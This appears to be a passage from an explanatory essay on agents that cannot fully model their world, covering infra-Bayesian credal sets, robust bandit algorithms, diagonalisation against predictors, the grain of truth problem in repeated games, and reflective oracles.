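Here κ is the credal set, ν is a distribution in it, *b* is the colour drawn and *r* is the reward. This agent values a ticket that pays 100 dollars for red at 40 dollars, and one that pays 100 dollars for black at the same amount. A Bayesian's values for the two tickets would have to add up to 100 dollars. In experiments, most people also value the two tickets equally, and value them less than the corresponding tickets for an urn they know is half red.

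Credal sets become more useful when a hypothesis covers only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every bit in an even position is zero. This hypothesis does not constrain the bits in odd positions, so its credal set contains every distribution in which the even-position bits are zero with probability 1, including those in which no computer could generate the odd-position bits.

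Suppose the agent can bet a dollar at even odds on each bit, or pass. On an even bit, betting on zero wins a dollar under every distribution in the set. On an odd bit, either bet loses a dollar under some distribution in the set, so passing has the best worst case. Over 1,000 bits the agent is certain to win 500 dollars. A Bayesian could also win on the even bits, but it must give every odd bit a definite probability too, and it will bet whenever that probability differs from one half, even though it may have no good reason to.

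The agent doesn't need to know in advance which credal set is right, because it has a prior over several of them, just as a Bayesian has a prior over distributions. If it gives equal probability to "all even bits are zero" and "all even bits are one", it can pass on the first even bit, see which hypothesis fails, and win on every even bit after that. The true world must still lie inside at least one of the credal sets, so the theory weakens realizability but does not remove it. The weaker requirement is much easier to meet, since the agent only needs a true description of some regularity in the world.

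Kosoy objects that ordinary Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An agent can only work with hypotheses that it can compute, so it gives a probability of one to the world being that simple. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether a learner must be able to compute the truth to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns the size of either the largest group in which every point is connected to every other or the largest group with no connections. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But a learner can tell which function it is by asking for its value on a network where every point is connected to every other. The reply accepted the example but called it contrived. It seems extremely implausible that anyone could in practice write down a set of hypotheses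 that an agent can feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the universe.

The same post describes an opponent who exploits a possibility that a Bayesian's hypotheses leave out. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them. The agent wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one, or it may refuse to play. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that the truth doesn't depend on his answer, so he expects to be right half the time and plays. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks him one he will get wrong. Bob loses 47.5 cents per round on average. An agent whose credal set leaves Omega's choice open refuses to play, because every way of playing has a negative worst case. Bob could protect himself by giving up his assumption, but then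 he would have to believe that his answers influence the facts.

### Changing one's mind consistently

Credal sets add a difficulty when the agent learns something. Updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' law, which is the obvious rule, can make an agent abandon its own plan.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. If a yellow ball is drawn, the agent wins 90 dollars. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, guesses red or black, and wins 90 dollars if the guess is right. Before the draw, planning to guess black guarantees an expected 60 dollars, because the agent wins on all 60 black and yellow balls. Planning to guess red guarantees an expected 30 dollars, since there may be no yellow balls. So the agent plans to guess black.

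The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each distribution separately, the worst case for guessing black is that the urn has no black balls, which makes the guess worthless. The worst case for guessing red is that the urn has 60 black balls, which still leaves a one in three chance of winning and an expected 30 dollars. The agent therefore switches to red, even though its original plan already accounted for learning that the ball is not yellow.

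Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by storing two extra numbers with each distribution. The scale factor records how probable the distribution made the events so far, and the offset records the reward the agent would have expected had it observed something else. If the urn has *k* black balls, guessing black is worth *k* dollars now plus an offset of 60 − *k* dollars from the yellow balls the agent did not draw, which totals 60 whatever *k* is. Guessing red is worth 30 dollars plus the same offset, and that total can be as low as 30. The agent therefore sticks to its earlier plan of guessing black, even though this update rule departs from Bayes' law.

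### Robust bandits

An agent that satisfies this theory still has to learn which of its credal sets is right, reasonably quickly and without too much computation. Researchers have studied this kind of learning mainly in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms", after the levers of slot machines) without knowing what rewards they give.

In a robust bandit problem, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. One hypothesis, *h*\*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. Each of the *T* rounds then has four steps:

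1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from the credal set *h*\*(*x*).
3. Chance draws an outcome *y* from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), which is a function it knows.

The learner's regret compares its total reward with the best amount that someone who knew *h*\* could have guaranteed:

$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big],\qquad V^*=\max_{x}\,\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

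Suppose arm A guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and arm B guarantees 0.3. Then *V*\* is 0.4, and regret over 1,000 rounds is measured against a total of 400. If B yields 0.9 every time, a learner that stays with A and collects 400 has no regret by this definition, though its regret would be 500 under ordinary definitions. Kosoy describes this weaker notion of regret as a tradeoff for making fewer assumptions.

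Kosoy illustrates the benefit with a system that sets a city's traffic lights. The residents of one district make a fairly constant number of leisure trips, but they divide them between the beach and the cinema depending on the weather, the films on offer and the lights themselves. The system can learn the total and treat the division as the adversary's choice. Kosoy proved that for a broad class of such problems regret grows only as √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

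That result put no limit on the learner's computing time, a serious gap in a theory for agents smaller than their world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) closes this gap for one class of problems, in which arms and outcomes are points in two balls of any dimension and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the arm and the average outcome must satisfy together. The learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on order √*T*, because the class includes a standard bandit problem with that known lower bound.

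The learner records, as an ellipsoid, which combinations of arm and average outcome it has found to be possible. When it works out an arm's worst case, it considers every possible outcome, but it raises the reward of outcomes that fit the ellipsoid poorly, so that they seldom count as the worst. It then repeatedly plays the arm with the best worst case. After each round it checks how well the average outcome so far fits the ellipsoid, and it requires a closer fit the longer it has played the arm. As long as the fit is close enough, the learner's reward is about what it expected. When the fit is too poor, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to account for the new average and chooses an arm again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of *T*. The learner may never discover all the equations' solutions,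 but the adversary never uses the ones it misses, so missing them doesn't reduce the learner's reward.

An earlier version of the algorithm considered only outcomes inside the ellipsoid, played each arm for a fixed number of rounds at a time and had regret of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra produced the improvement, working from the two researchers' notes. Over a million rounds, it lowers the regret's order of magnitude from 10,000 to 1,000.

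Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. It becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, if the arms fill a general polytope, or if the equations become slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when one knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. So the efficient case seems close to the limit of what is feasible. The efficient case also has no lasting state, so an action never changes which situation the learner faces next. Kosoy and Appel have proved regret bounds for some settings with lasting state, but without bounds on computing time.

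### A first experiment

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set of distributions, its choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly, as the theory requires.

Their main test has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets imply runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of that loss on each pull of the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian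 agents have a prior for both. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
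| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm until it led to disaster. Thompson sampling barely helped, with a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far worse than the other agents. Its median regret was 39.6, the same as an agent would get by pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

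The experiment is less relevant to non-realizability than its motivation suggests, because the Bayesian agent that expected 1 percent had the true world among its hypotheses, with a prior of about one in 200. By the loss bound, its predictions were at most 7.6 bits worse than those of an agent that knew the true world. Its bad prior still led it to lose hundreds of points of reward, which illustrates how little the bound implies about actions.

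In another test, the agents knew only that one arm's chance of giving a reward lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these chances could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which had the higher minimum chance. It outperformed Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of chances, but Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm. They also say that their implementation handles only a small number of hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes, and has no lasting state.

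### Is planning for the worst too cautious?

A person who planned only for the worst case would have to assume that she might die within the minute, so she would never save for retirement. In the results for mostly safe worlds, an agent loses out through the same kind of caution.

Defenders of the theory reply that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, then averages over hypotheses in the usual way. Suppose it gives 95 percent to an ordinary bandit problem and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, including a meteor strike. If the worst case under the second hypothesis is equally bad for every action, it lowers the value of every action equally and doesn't affect the choice. The agent can also have a hypothesis that limits the chance of a meteor to one in a billion, and rely on it once the evidence supports it. The theory uses the worst case because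 it yields a guarantee. If the true world lies in one of the credal sets and the agent can learn which, it will eventually earn at least what that set guarantees. Assuming the best case would give no such guarantee.

The reply works when the agent has probabilities for its hypotheses and disaster would make all actions equally useless. The trap experiment met neither condition. The agent had no probability for risky worlds, and the worse arm was safe in every risky world, so the possibility of a trap decided almost every choice. Giving risky worlds a probability of 1 percent would have removed nearly all of the loss in the mostly safe setting. But with that same prior, the Bayesian agent lost about 600 points when most worlds were risky. Someone has to decide which uncertainties get a probability and which stay open. Infra-Bayesianism works with either decision but doesn't determine which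 is right.

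## Why can some worlds not be predicted by anything inside them?

Making an agent larger doesn't help it predict a world that reacts to its predictions, though it often helps in other worlds because a larger agent has room for better hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone trying to map the final route of a road under construction, when the builders will see the map and deliberately depart from it. If the map shows the road passing north of a lake, they take it south, and vice versa. Even a mapmaker who knows everything about the builders, including this habit, can't draw an accurate map.

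The sentence "This sentence is not true" causes the same trouble. If it is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. As with the map, the thing described depends on the description. An accurate map must be a fixed point, meaning that it still matches the road after the builders have reacted to it. If the builders ignore the map, there is exactly one fixed point, and the mapmaker can find it by studying the builders. Every map is a fixed point if the builders follow any map they see, and no map is if they contradict every one.

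The problem arises only if the builders see the map. A second mapmaker who hides her map from them can draw the opposite of the first map and be right.

### The diagonal argument

A similar construction defeats any program that predicts a sequence of bits. Let *P* be such a program. It reads the bits so far and gives a probability that the next bit is a one. The following procedure produces a sequence that *P* cannot learn to predict:

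1. Run *P* on the bits so far.
2. If *P* gives "one" a probability of one half or less, make the next bit a one. Otherwise, make it a zero.
3. Add this bit to the sequence and start again.

At every step, *P* gives a probability of at least one half to the wrong bit. Since *P* is a program, the procedure that generates the sequence is also a program, so the sequence is computable. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) uses the same construction against any rule for forecasting an opponent's moves.

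Laplace's rule of succession, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives a simple example. Its probability for a one starts at 1/2, so the first bit is a one. The probability is then 2/3, so the second bit is a zero. Next it is 1/2 again, then 3/5, then 1/2, and the sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. This pattern is easy to predict, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

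A better program would detect the alternation, but the procedure produces a different sequence for that program, which it will fail to predict. Adding memory or speed doesn't help, because the result is another program with its own contrary sequence. However, no computable sequence is unpredictable to every program. A program that runs *P* and forecasts the opposite will predict *P*'s contrary sequence perfectly. The Solomonoff prior eventually predicts every computable sequence, which is possible only because it is uncomputable.

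Any Bayesian agent whose predictions are computable loses at least one bit per observation on its contrary sequence. By the loss bound, none of its hypotheses can predict that sequence better than a coin flip in the long run either. The agent's hypotheses therefore include neither this computable world nor a good approximation of it.

This can happen even if the predictor is not part of the world, because the contrary sequence is only a list of bits. It would be a remarkable coincidence if nature produced the contrary sequence of one particular program, but much less of one if the world contained other agents, who may benefit from working out what the predictor expects and doing something else.

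### Two players who simulate each other

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player A wins if the sides match, and player B wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other's moves, A would match B's coin and B would avoid matching A's, which is impossible. Rock-paper-scissors has the same problem.

Suppose both players, A and B, are programs, and each has the other's source code. A runs B to see what B will do, but B begins by running A, which begins by running B, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned. He does this by reasoning about what Westley thinks Vizzini will think.

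Wolpert's computer could simulate its own universe because its answers could arrive late, but here each player needs the answer before moving. Limiting how long the players simulate each other helps only one of them, because each would need a longer limit than the other. If A stops simulating after a million steps and shows heads, B can simulate A for slightly longer, predict heads and show tails.

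Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If B shows heads with probability *q*, A can expect to win 2*q* − 1 dollars by showing heads and 1 − 2*q* by showing tails. These are equal only when *q* is one half. If both players show heads half the time, neither can gain by switching, and each can correctly forecast the other's probabilities. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move with probability one third.

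Demski and Garrabrant object that this works only by "telling the agents what the world looks like". An equilibrium describes players whose forecasts are already right, but doesn't explain how they could have learned to make them. It also separates agents from the rest of the world and applies a special rule to them, which Demski and Garrabrant consider almost as bad as dualism. They want agents that learn about each other from experience, as AIXI learns about its environment.

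### The grain of truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) gives conditions under which such learning succeeds. The players repeat a game forever, and each has a prior over the others' strategies. A strategy gives the probability of each move after every possible history. Each player knows their own payoffs and chooses a best response to their beliefs, meaning a strategy that maximizes their expected total payoff, with later payoffs counting for less.

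If every player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, then the players' forecasts of future play converge to the true probabilities. This follows from an extension of the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. Players who forecast correctly and respond optimally are close to a Nash equilibrium almost by definition. They may still be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise, but Kalai and Lehrer showed that some approximate equilibrium leads to nearly the same play as theirs.

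The condition looks easy to meet because the probability can be tiny, but all the players have to meet it at once. A's strategy is a best response to A's uncertainty about B, and B's prior must include that strategy. B's strategy is a best response to B's uncertainty about A, and A's prior must include that one. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies Π such that

$$\pi^*_w\in\Pi$$

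where π\*<sub>*w*</sub> is a best response for a player whose prior *w* covers the strategies in Π. A Nash equilibrium solves this trivially if each player considers only the strategy that the other in fact plays, but then they have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies certainly contains the best responses, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each of its members a positive probability.

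*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that includes the best response to the strategies in it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays more in that round, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever, so it is also in the class.

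The class stops working if one adds tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. After both players have defected, a player who thinks the other may be using tit-for-tat may do best to offer cooperation again, which no strategy in the enlarged class does. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the first rich class that solves the problem came 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper and uses reflective oracles.

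### The evil twin

Meanwhile, several results suggested that no such class existed. Nachbar's 1997 paper illustrates the obstacle with matching pennies. Each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or flips a fair coin, and gives each possibility some probability. A player's forecasts become accurate if the other player does one of these things.

However, none of the three strategies is a best response to these beliefs, because a best response has to use what the player learns. A could start with either heads or tails and then always show the side B showed first. B could also start with either side and then always show the opposite of A's first move.

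Suppose both happen to start with heads. From the second round on, A shows heads, B shows tails, and A loses a dollar every time. After the second round, A has seen both sides of B's coin, so its only remaining hypothesis is that B is flipping a fair coin. A therefore sees no reason to change and goes on losing forever.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, proved that enlarging the class does not solve the problem. For many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs can meet three conditions together:

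- **Learnability:** the players learn to forecast each other whenever both use strategies that the other considers possible.
- **Diversity:** the strategies that the players consider possible include simple variations of one another.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response among the strategies that the other considers possible.

For any deterministic strategy *s* that A might use in matching pennies, the proof constructs an "evil twin", a strategy for B that works out what *s* will do next and shows the other side. The twin's program is only about one line longer than the program for *s*, so a class that contains *s* because it is simple should contain the twin too. If A uses *s* against the twin, A loses every round. By learnability, A eventually foresees these losses and would do better to abandon *s*, so *s* is not a best response. Since *s* was arbitrary, no deterministic strategy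 in the class is a best response.

Randomising does not help. A player who randomises optimally must be indifferent between the moves it randomises between, so picking one of them by a fixed rule would be just as good. The full diversity condition requires the class to contain such a deterministic strategy for every randomised one, and the evil twin has already ruled that strategy out.

This is the diagonal argument again, with an opponent in place of the contrary sequence. If the class consists of all programs up to a certain length, the best response is a longer program, and adding longer programs to the class makes the best response longer still. Nachbar compares his result to Dawid's 1985 point that a Bayesian who considers a broad enough set of processes possible will predict by a rule more complicated than any of them. Nachbar writes that in a game, it is as though each player were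 certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

In "fictitious play", an old model of learning in games, each player treats the other as a coin with an unknown bias and responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves. In matching pennies, these frequencies approach one half, as they would in equilibrium, but neither player is usually randomising, and neither has learned to forecast the other's next move. In some larger games, play goes round in cycles that are obvious to an outside observer but the players never notice.

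Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that Nachbar's learnability condition demands too much, because players don't need to be able to learn strategies that no sensible opponent would use. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every day and want to pass without a collision. An evil twin would keep choosing the side that makes them collide, which is as bad for the twin as for the other driver. Norman shows that learning is possible in many games of this kind once such strategies are excluded. But in matching pennies the evil twin wins by playing this way, so the impossibility result still holds, at least for players who care little about later rounds.

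### When players do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming anything about which strategies the players consider possible. In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day. If the coins match, B buys A a snack, and if they differ, A buys B one. Each of the four outcomes has a different snack, and neither player knows how much the other likes any of them.

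If both players chose definite moves and forecast each other well, one of them would have chosen the wrong move. So at least one must intend to randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both moves are exactly equally good. Suppose the history so far leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. Then B must satisfy

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone})+0.873\,u(\text{eat chips})=0.127\,u(\text{drink coke})+0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

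where *u* is the value B puts on each outcome. The left side is the value of showing heads and the right side is the value of showing tails. B's tastes were fixed before the game began, while the forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so B could have made only finitely many different forecasts. If B's tastes can take any value in some range, the probability that they satisfy one of these equations exactly is zero. So neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

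This version of the argument builds on work by James Jordan and assumes that the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who also care about future rounds. In a game like matching pennies, where one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, players who forecast well would both have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero. The result holds for any prior and any way of learning from the observed moves.

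This result depends on perfect rationality, since a player who ignored payoff differences of a thousandth of a cent could still randomise. Nachbar's later theorem is harder to avoid this way because it also covers players who only come close to a best response, provided they stay close enough throughout the game.

### Unrealistic or inconsistent

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that realizability means something different in games than in machine learning. In machine learning, the assumption may be unrealistic, but it is usually consistent. A coin could have one of the biases the agent considers, even if it actually has another. In a game, the assumption may be inconsistent. If two players consider only the three simple strategies for matching pennies, and each gives all three some probability, they cannot both be right about the other and respond optimally.

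This kind of failure arises because each player's behaviour depends on what the other expects. Size has little to do with it, since matching pennies has only four outcomes and the impossibility results assume no limit on the players' memory or computing power.

One response is to stop trying to forecast the opponent completely. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as a possible solution because its hypotheses can leave parts of the world undescribed. In matching pennies, a player that assumes nothing about the opponent's strategy can flip a fair coin and break even on average against anyone who can't see the flip, including an evil twin. But that player will also only break even against someone who always shows heads, unless one of its hypotheses describes that pattern. The solution with reflective oracles keeps complete forecasts but drops Nachbar's requirement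 that every randomised strategy have a deterministic counterpart in the class.

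## What do reflective oracles solve?

Reflective oracles let programs forecast each other, and even themselves, by making some of the forecasts random. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult in a single step to answer questions no ordinary program can answer. The best-known example is a halting oracle, which reports whether a given program ever stops. In matching pennies, a player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but not an opponent who also has one.

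Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question consists of a program *M* and a fraction *p*, and asks roughly whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. A reflective oracle *O* obeys two rules:

$$P(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

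If neither condition holds, the oracle may return 0, return 1, or randomize between them. It draws each answer separately, so two programs that make the same query may receive different answers.

Suppose *M* rolls a die and outputs 1 for a six and 0 otherwise. The oracle must answer 1 when *p* is 0.1 and 0 when *p* is 0.2. It can answer either way only when *p* is exactly one sixth. An agent can find the probability that *M* outputs 1 to within a thousandth by asking ten questions, halving the range each time, without running *M*.

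### A program that contradicts its own forecast

The difficult cases are programs that query the oracle about themselves, which the quine trick makes possible. Suppose a program *M* queries the oracle about whether *M* outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability *x*, *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

- If *x* is below one half, *M* outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so *x* would have to be 1.
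- If *x* is above one half, *M* outputs 0 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so *x* would have to be 0.
- If *x* is exactly one half, *M* outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither rule applies, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this question by flipping a fair coin. *M* still contradicts each answer it receives, so only the oracle's probability is right.

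If *M* queries the oracle about *p* = 0.3 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.7, so *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.3. A consistent solution also exists if *M* repeats the original query 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer. The only one is again for the oracle to return 0 and 1 with equal probability.

A program that asks the oracle about its own output and repeats the answer has three consistent solutions: the oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0, or flip a fair coin. Many different oracles therefore satisfy the definition, and they give different answers about programs like this one.

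### Why a consistent oracle exists

It isn't obvious that one oracle can satisfy the rules for every program at once, since programs can ask about programs that ask about them. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that it can by finding a fixed point. They begin with a guess that gives every question a probability of the answer 1, and every program a probability of the output 1. Two rules then revise the guess:

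1. Each program's new probability follows from its next step of computation. If that step is a coin flip or a question to the oracle, the new probability is the average over the possible results, weighted by how likely the guess makes them.
2. The new probability of the answer 1 is 1 if the program's guessed probability is above *p*, and 0 if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, any probability is permitted.

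A guess that is one of its own permitted revisions is a fixed point, and it describes a reflective oracle.

The program that contradicts its forecast shows why the second rule must permit any probability in a tie. On a graph with the guessed *x* along the bottom and the revised *x* up the side, the revised value is 1 when the guess is below one half and 0 when it is above. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal, but this graph jumps from 1 to 0 and misses it. Permitting every value at one half adds a vertical line that joins the two pieces, and the diagonal crosses that line at its midpoint.

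Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to many dimensions, and a later version covers infinitely many. The theorem applies here because any mixture of two guesses is also a guess, any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted, and the graph has no gaps. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one.

### From oracles to Nash equilibria

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose the better of two actions by asking one question. Let *u*(1) and *u*(0) be the expected values of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

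$$P(E=1)=\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

The probability that *E* outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks about *E* at *p* = 1/2 and takes the action that matches the answer. Suppose action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, with payoffs scaled so that 20 dollars counts as 1. Then *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the 20 dollars. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

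When two such agents play matching pennies, with 1 standing for heads, player A's program *E* runs player B to see what B does. Running B takes only one question to the oracle, so this doesn't start an endless regress. If B shows heads with probability *q*, A's *E* outputs 1 with probability *q*. If A shows heads with probability *r*, B's *E* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *q* were above one half, A would always show heads, so B would always show tails and *q* would be 0, which is a contradiction. A value below one half leads to a similar contradiction, so both players must show heads half the time.

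Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in every game with finitely many players and actions, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys its rules on the questions they ask. They also proved, conversely, that for any finite set of questions about programs that consult the oracle a limited number of times, one can construct a game whose equilibria give consistent answers.

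Reflective oracles answer one of Demski and Garrabrant's objections to game theory, that it needs a special rule for agents. Here the world is a program that includes the other players, and the agent treats them the same way it would treat rocks or clouds. The players' randomness comes from the oracle's randomness.

Many games have several equilibria, and the oracle determines which one the players reach. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each may keep left or right. Both keep left under one reflective oracle, both keep right under another, and each flips a coin under a third.

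### Approaching an oracle step by step

Leike and colleagues replaced the pure existence proof with a procedure that finds a reflective oracle in the limit. It puts all possible questions in a list and builds up a table of answers:

1. At stage *k*, the table covers the first *k* questions. For each of them it gives a probability of answering 1, in multiples of 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.
2. The procedure runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps each, using the table in place of the oracle.
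3. If the outputs so far contradict the table, the procedure rejects it.
4. If the table survives, the procedure extends it to one more question and makes the earlier answers slightly more precise. If every extension fails, it goes back and tries a different table.

There are 729 possible tables at stage 3, since each of three questions has nine possible probabilities. The number is finite at every stage, so the procedure can return to any given stage only finitely often. The existence proof guarantees that it never runs out of tables altogether. Every answer therefore converges.

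This makes the oracle limit-computable. The procedure may revise its answer to the first question even after a billion stages, unlike a program for π, which can guarantee the first hundred digits. Leike and colleagues mean approximation in this weak sense when they write that their results can be "computationally approximated arbitrarily closely".

Even so, it improves on AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI is limit-computable only if it may take slightly suboptimal actions. The version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is limit-computable even if it must take the best action.

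Limit-computability also implies that a reflective oracle can't decide which programs halt. If it could, a program could use it to compute the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a question about that same program. The program could then always output 0 if the probability was above one half and always output 1 otherwise, and no answer would be consistent. Reflective oracles avoid this paradox because asking the question returns only a 0 or a 1, not the probability.

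### A class that contains its own best responses

To solve the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues propose the class of all strategies that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy, because a program can ignore the oracle.

It also contains the players' forecasts. A Bayesian forecast averages over all programs, but some programs never produce an output, and no general test identifies them. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for *p* below 0.3 and 0 for *p* above 0.5. Between those values it may give either answer. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, its answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single point. That point is used as the program's probability of outputting 1, so every program gives complete forecasts.

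Finally, the class contains best responses. An ordinary program can calculate the values of two actions more and more precisely until one is clearly higher, but it will never stop if they are equal. A program with the oracle can choose by asking one question. If the values differ, the answer gives the better action, and if they are equal, either answer is right.

The class therefore never needs enlarging, because the best responses were in it from the start.

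### Which players reach an equilibrium

If all players know the game and each other's strategies, mutually optimal strategies always exist within the class. It is harder to determine what players can learn, which depends on whether they know the game and on how they choose their actions.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of a repeated game and their own payoffs | Best response to their beliefs | With probability one, play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium |
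| Only that the game is one the oracle's programs can describe | Best response to their beliefs | They may never come close to an equilibrium |
| Only that the game is one the oracle's programs can describe | Thompson sampling | The probability that each player is close to a best response approaches one |

The first result is the one that Kalai and Lehrer wanted. Leike and colleagues had said that it followed from their work, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, report that that paper contained neither a proof nor the necessary class of strategies. Leike and colleagues also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

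Repairing the argument required a single strategy in the class that could represent a player's complete uncertainty about an opponent. A weighted average of all strategies is the natural choice, but weights like Solomonoff's add up to less than one, and a program can approach their total only from below. The solution is a program that contains its own text, queries the oracle for its own probabilities over the moves so far, and uses them to scale its forecast of the next move. For every strategy in the class, the resulting forecasts give any course of play at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it, which is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to apply.

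The second row of the table shows that a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always shows heads and wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing strategy. But each starts out nearly certain that any departure from its own pattern will bring a reward of zero forever, so neither ever tries one and learns that this belief is false.

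Thompson sampling overcomes this because it sometimes acts on hypotheses that are probably wrong. A player follows each hypothesis it draws until only a small, preset share of the total value of future rewards is left. That share gets smaller over time, so the player follows later hypotheses for longer. The number of rounds also depends on how much the player cares about the future. If each reward counts for 10 percent less than the one before, less than half of the value is left after seven rounds. The players need not know the rules, or even that other players exist. They learn to respond well in the situations that arise, but not necessarily in others.

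### How the oracle gets around the impossibility results

Nachbar's evil twin is in the oracle's class, but it can't exploit a player who randomises in a tie. The twin can ask the oracle what that player will do, but the oracle's answer is randomised independently of the player's actual move.

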